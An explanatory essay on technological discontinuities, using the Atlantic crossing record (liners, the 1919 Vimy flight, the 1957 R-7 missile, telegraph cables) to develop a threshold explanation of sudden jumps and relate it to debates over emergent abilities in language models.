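AI Impacts offers two tentative explanations. One is that flying was a fundamentally new way to cross the ocean, which fits the idea that discontinuities tend to come from more fundamental advances. The other is that discontinuities may be more common in metrics that get less attention. The Blue Riband drew a lot of attention, and its records rose in small steps. Fewer people seem to have cared about the Atlantic record in the later era of flight, when there were several discontinuities. For example, the captain's description of the 1979 crossing makes it sound like an improvised attempt. AI Impacts takes this pattern as weak support for the second explanation.

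The largest jump of the flying era, in 1919, is an obvious problem for the attention hypothesis. Newspapers around the world followed the race, and several firms competed for a major prize. Brown and Bott report that each firm typically spent far more on such a contest than the prize was worth.

But the competitors were not really trying to set a speed record. A crew could have taken the full 72 hours and still won, which over 1,680 nautical miles is an average of 23 knots, slower than the *Mauretania*. The prize was for getting across at all, so the difficult parts were carrying enough fuel, keeping the engines running and finding the way, and the record speed was a by-product. On this reading, people paid a great deal of attention to the crossing but little to its speed, and the hypothesis holds in a narrower form.

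Even so, the comparison between eras is weak evidence. Ships and aircraft differ in much more than the attention their records received, and aircraft may have had more room to improve. Frequent record attempts also affect the measurement, because they tend to divide a large gain into several small ones. Grace lists the relationship between effort and discontinuities as an open question, and the Atlantic data are not enough to answer it.

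The new-means explanation does better, since the 1858 cable was also a new way of crossing and produced a large robust discontinuity. Still, novelty is clearly not enough. The R34 was as different from a liner as the Vimy was, yet would have been only 16 years ahead. The steamship is an earlier case. IEEE Spectrum reports that sailing ships usually took about six weeks to go west, while in April 1838 the steamer *Great Western* took fifteen and a half days, at about 8.7 knots. That is a big improvement on a typical passage, but not necessarily on the record, and AI Impacts' data on fast sailing ships are too poor to show whether steam produced a discontinuity.

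The Vimy was the first machine that could keep up an aeroplane's speed all the way across the Atlantic, so its first crossing was faster than those of the R34 and the NC-4. The R34, an airship, had the range but cruised at a modest speed, while the NC-4, a flying boat, was fast but had to stop along the way.

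## How a threshold turns steady improvement into a jump

Aeroplanes had been faster than liners for more than a decade before one of them crossed the Atlantic nonstop. Their speed had no effect on the crossing record until then, because the record includes only vehicles that reach the other side. Grace thinks this is why the 1919 jump happened. Her explanation amounts to a rule:

**crossing record = highest speed among vehicles with enough range to span the ocean**

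A threshold is a minimum that a technology must reach on one dimension before its performance on another counts toward the record. Here the threshold is range. An aeroplane that can fly only 90% of the way across the Atlantic affects the record no more than one that can't take off.

A jump also requires the newcomer to improve faster than the incumbent and to be well ahead by the time it passes the threshold. Without a threshold, a newcomer that starts behind and improves faster eventually overtakes the incumbent, and the record then rises more steeply but doesn't jump. In Grace's example, rockets climb higher every year and eventually pass everything else, so the graph of the overall altitude record has a corner where they cross. With a threshold, the newcomer overtakes the incumbent before its results count toward the record, so its whole lead enters the record at once.

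### Speed and range before 1919

Aircraft records fit this account well. The table compares the best values by the end of each year with the 1,680 nautical miles that Alcock and Brown had to cover.

| Year | Longest flight (nautical miles) | Share of the 1919 crossing | Highest speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 21 | 1% | 33 |
| 1909 | 126 | 8% | 42 |
| 1911 | 400 | 24% | 72 |
| 1913 | 551 | 33% | 110 |
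| 1914 | 1,026 | 61% | 110 |

Louis Blériot flew at 42 knots in August 1909, a few weeks before the *Mauretania* set her record. By September 1913, the official airspeed record was already above the Vimy's crossing speed of 106 knots.

That record shows no sign of a jump around 1919. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976. It amounted to 19 years' progress and came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. The official series has a gap from 1913 to 1920 that could in principle hide a jump, but the first record after the war was 171 miles per hour, up from 127, which is a slower rate of gain than before the war.

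Grace also considers the first aeroplane, the Wright Flyer of 1903, which had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour (26 knots). Liners reached that speed as an average in 1909, so if the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been about six years ahead of them, too little to count as a discontinuity. She adds that this compares a momentary top speed with an average over thousands of miles, and that the Flyer would probably not have been ahead if both speeds were measured the same way. On its first flight, into a gusty wind, it made only about 7 miles per hour over the ground.

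### What each year of delay added

Suppose, for simplicity, that aircraft speed rose evenly from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 knots in 1919, or 5 knots a year, while liners gained their usual 0.22 knots a year. Aircraft then gained as much speed each year as liners did in about 23 years. Liners also advanced by one year in that time, so each year that aircraft still lacked the range to cross the Atlantic added about 22 years of liner progress to the eventual jump.

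| Year in which aircraft get the range | Crossing speed (knots) | Years ahead of liners |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 | 6 |
| 1907 | 46 | 92 |
| 1911 | 66 | 179 |
| 1915 | 86 | 265 |
| 1919 | 106 | 351 |

In this model, a delay of a few months is enough for a moderate discontinuity, and a delay until 1908 is enough for a large one. More generally, for linear trends,

**years added per year of delay = (newcomer's annual gain / incumbent's annual gain) − 1**

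If aircraft and liners improve at the same rate, waiting adds nothing to the jump, so the slow progress of liners matters as much as the fast progress of aircraft. With exponential trends, the same formula applies to percentage growth (strictly, to growth in logarithms), and each year of delay adds only about six years to the jump. Sixteen years of delay therefore add about 96 years, which together with the initial six give roughly the 101 years that the flight scores on an exponential trend.

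Real progress was less even than in the simplified model. The speed records in the first table come from short sprints by racing machines, which could not have carried enough fuel to cross an ocean. A better guide is the German pilot Karl Ingold's flight in February 1914, which covered 1,056 land miles in 16 hours and 20 minutes, an average of 56 knots. An aeroplane crossing the Atlantic at that speed in 1914 would have been about 130 years ahead of the liners, compared with more than 200 in the simplified model. The model is right about the direction, but it shows the lead appearing too early.

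Ingold was in the air for almost exactly as long as Alcock and Brown, who covered 1.8 times the distance because they flew faster, with help from the wind. So range and speed were not really separate for aeroplanes. A faster aeroplane flies further in the same number of hours, so the first one to cross is more likely to be fast. But a slow aircraft with enough fuel could also cross, as the airship R34 did at 32 knots.

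### The missile of 1957

A ballistic missile can't cross slowly. Its engines burn only at the start, after which it coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the best launch angle is 45 degrees and

**range = (launch speed)² / g**

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The horizontal speed is the launch speed divided by √2. To cover the 1,600 miles or so of the shortest Atlantic crossing, a missile has to start at about 5,000 metres per second. Its horizontal speed is then about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots, which agrees with Grace's figure of about 7,000.

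The first missile to travel an intercontinental distance was the Soviet R-7, in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at around 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the previous trend, since the previous record was a piston-engined airliner's 288 knots. The R-7's speed is fairly uncertain, but it was probably at least 5,000 knots. This uncertainty makes little difference to the classification, because the missile would have been less than 100 years ahead only if its horizontal speed was below 2,314 knots, and a projectile that slow travels less than 300 kilometres.

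The formula guarantees that any missile able to cross the Atlantic would be extremely fast by the standards of 1957, but physics alone did not guarantee the jump, as Grace points out. The same missile would have been on trend if aircraft had reached several thousand knots first, or if rockets had improved no faster than aircraft and so crossed much later.

### Seeing a jump coming

Someone who watched only the Atlantic record would have had no warning of the jumps in 1919 and 1957, but someone who followed the development of aircraft and rockets could have had quite a lot. Grace argues that a forecaster could have seen rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds, worked out the speed a rocket needs for intercontinental range, and predicted a jump in delivery speed when rockets reached it.

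The same approach works moderately well for aeroplanes. The distance record rose from 126 nautical miles in December 1909 to 1,026 in June 1914, or by nearly 60% a year. At that pace it would have reached 1,680 in 1915. A forecaster who combined this with Ingold's 56 knots would have expected a jump of around 130 years. This forecast correctly predicts a jump, but the date is four years too early (the war is an obvious reason) and the size is less than half the actual 351 years. The two errors are connected, because aircraft kept getting faster during the delay. The calculation is also made in hindsight. A forecaster in 1914 would have had to consider airships as well, and would then have expected a much smaller jump.

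If the threshold account is right, progress should also usually be faster after the jump than before, because the record then follows the newcomer's trend. Grace found a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the project's 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. This is consistent with the threshold account, but a fundamentally better technology might also bring both a jump and faster progress without any threshold. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. She also left open whether thresholds are a common cause of discontinuities and whether they are the right way to think about aircraft and missiles.

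### Cables and poor first versions

Grace's examples of the threshold pattern are aircraft and missiles. For the telegraph, AI Impacts cites only the narrowness of the metric. The first transatlantic cable still fits part of the pattern. Telegraphs were already much faster than ships over shorter distances, but a transatlantic cable was useless unless it spanned the whole ocean, and every earlier cable was less than a sixth of the length needed.

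Longer telegraph cables are slower. The Black Sea line carried a 25-word message at about 3,000 knots, compared with 455 for the first Atlantic cable, which was still far faster than a ship. The telegraph's lead over ships was so large to begin with that its jump, unlike the aeroplane's, did not depend on years of further improvement below the threshold.

The 1866 jump needs another explanation, since a cable had already crossed the Atlantic. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, offers one that seems to fit. He thinks the first version of a major new technology is almost always terrible and that rapid improvement tends to follow. Designers trying to reach a milestone improve whatever it requires, often at the expense of everything else. The Vimy's builders, for example, replaced bombs with fuel. A design without such sacrifices is harder to build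 and takes longer, so another team may reach the milestone first.

On this view, a vehicle that has only just passed a threshold should perform poorly on other dimensions. The Vimy was indeed slow for an aircraft, with an airspeed of only about 89 knots, while an American fighter had reached about 142 knots in August 1918. It set the crossing record by a wide margin because the other vehicles it was compared with were ships. A machine of little practical use can therefore still produce a large discontinuity.

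Korzekwa's other examples include the first steamship to cross the Atlantic, which was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser, whose spot was too dim to photograph for publication. He describes four patterns but has not checked them systematically, and he gives about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. The clearest exception he knows of is the first nuclear weapon. Its designers had to produce something usable quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before their first test.

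### The objection about metrics

When AI Impacts posted Korzekwa's article on LessWrong, an anonymous commenter disputed the nuclear example and then the whole approach, arguing that anyone who can choose the technology, the metric and the period can find whatever pattern they like. The commenter wrote, "Zoom in far enough and any curve looks smooth, including a hard AI takeoff" (a very abrupt rise to superhuman ability). If every invention has some smooth metric, we learn nothing from finding one. The commenter would rather forecast from physics. For example, early measurements of atomic masses were a better guide to the power of nuclear weapons than the history of conventional explosives was.

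The commenter also claimed that the first telegraph cable improved transatlantic delay more than ten-million-fold, which shows how much the size of an improvement can depend on the metric. A fast ship took about nine days, and a ten-millionth of that is 0.08 seconds, so the figure is presumably for a single electrical pulse. For a readable message of 140 characters, the improvement was 32-fold.

AI Impacts excluded contrived metrics, metrics that nobody cares about, and metrics very close to others already known to contain a discontinuity. For instance, if explosive power per gram jumps, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb will jump too. These rules help, but they leave a lot of freedom in choosing a metric. The group listed eight reasonable ways to measure progress in cotton gins, and its choice of metric often depended on which data it could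 find.

Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law. He agreed that nuclear weapons broke the pattern, and thought this should make people more worried about advanced AI. But he did not think physics alone explained why the first bomb was so effective. The laser had at least as large a physical advantage over earlier light sources, yet the first laser was not very useful. He thought this was because lasers were cheap to build and improve, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which gave its builders a strong reason to get it right the first time.

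The objection is a good one against any general claim that progress is smooth or sudden. It has less force against the threshold explanation, which predicts which metrics should jump. A record with an entry requirement should jump when a fast new technology first meets the requirement, but that technology's own speed record should not. In 1919 the Atlantic crossing record jumped and the airspeed record did not. The commenter's preferred method and Grace's also agree on the missile, because its minimum speed can be calculated from the projectile formula without any historical trend. But these two or three cases are a weak test of the explanation, because they helped to suggest it.

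### AI trends and all-or-nothing tests

Korzekwa expects that if AI follows the historical patterns, major new capabilities will first appear in systems that are generally poor, and much better systems will follow quickly. A multi-billion-dollar effort by a state could be an exception, as the atomic bomb was. He treats this as a starting point for thinking about AI and doubts that AI will fully fit the patterns.

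AI Impacts measured two trends in AI and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either, though ten years is a demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) covers the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the most notable departure from the trend was a four-year jump in 2008. Even a weak program can have a chess rating, so the threshold explanation would not predict a jump. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines the program that won the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling contest. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every entrant in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. No earlier data than those two years was available, so the result is weak evidence about the longer trend.

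Tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer a closer parallel to the Atlantic threshold. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness might come from the scoring, because many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model gets each one right with the same independent probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The skill improves evenly, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found gradual, predictable improvement when they used smoother measures, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct word.

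Later work suggests that scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still improved only after the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that started from different random points and were trained to add numbers. Their results fell into two separate groups even on a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any one piece of the correct answer, which rules out an artificial cut-off as the whole explanation. The measure is still strict, though, because one bad piece determines the score.

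Researchers still dispute whether emergent abilities appear suddenly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks gradual on a finer measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of a metric is only half the issue, and that what a score means for mastering the task also matters. If a user needs a program that runs, a nearly correct one may be worthless, and the all-or-nothing score then measures something real, as the Atlantic record did.

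In such cases, a finer measure might give the kind of warning that aircraft range gave before 1919. But Du and colleagues' result shows a limit to this. Training loss falls gradually, so one can track it, but that helps only if one knows the level at which a new ability will appear. Aviators in 1914 knew roughly what range they needed because they knew how wide the Atlantic was.
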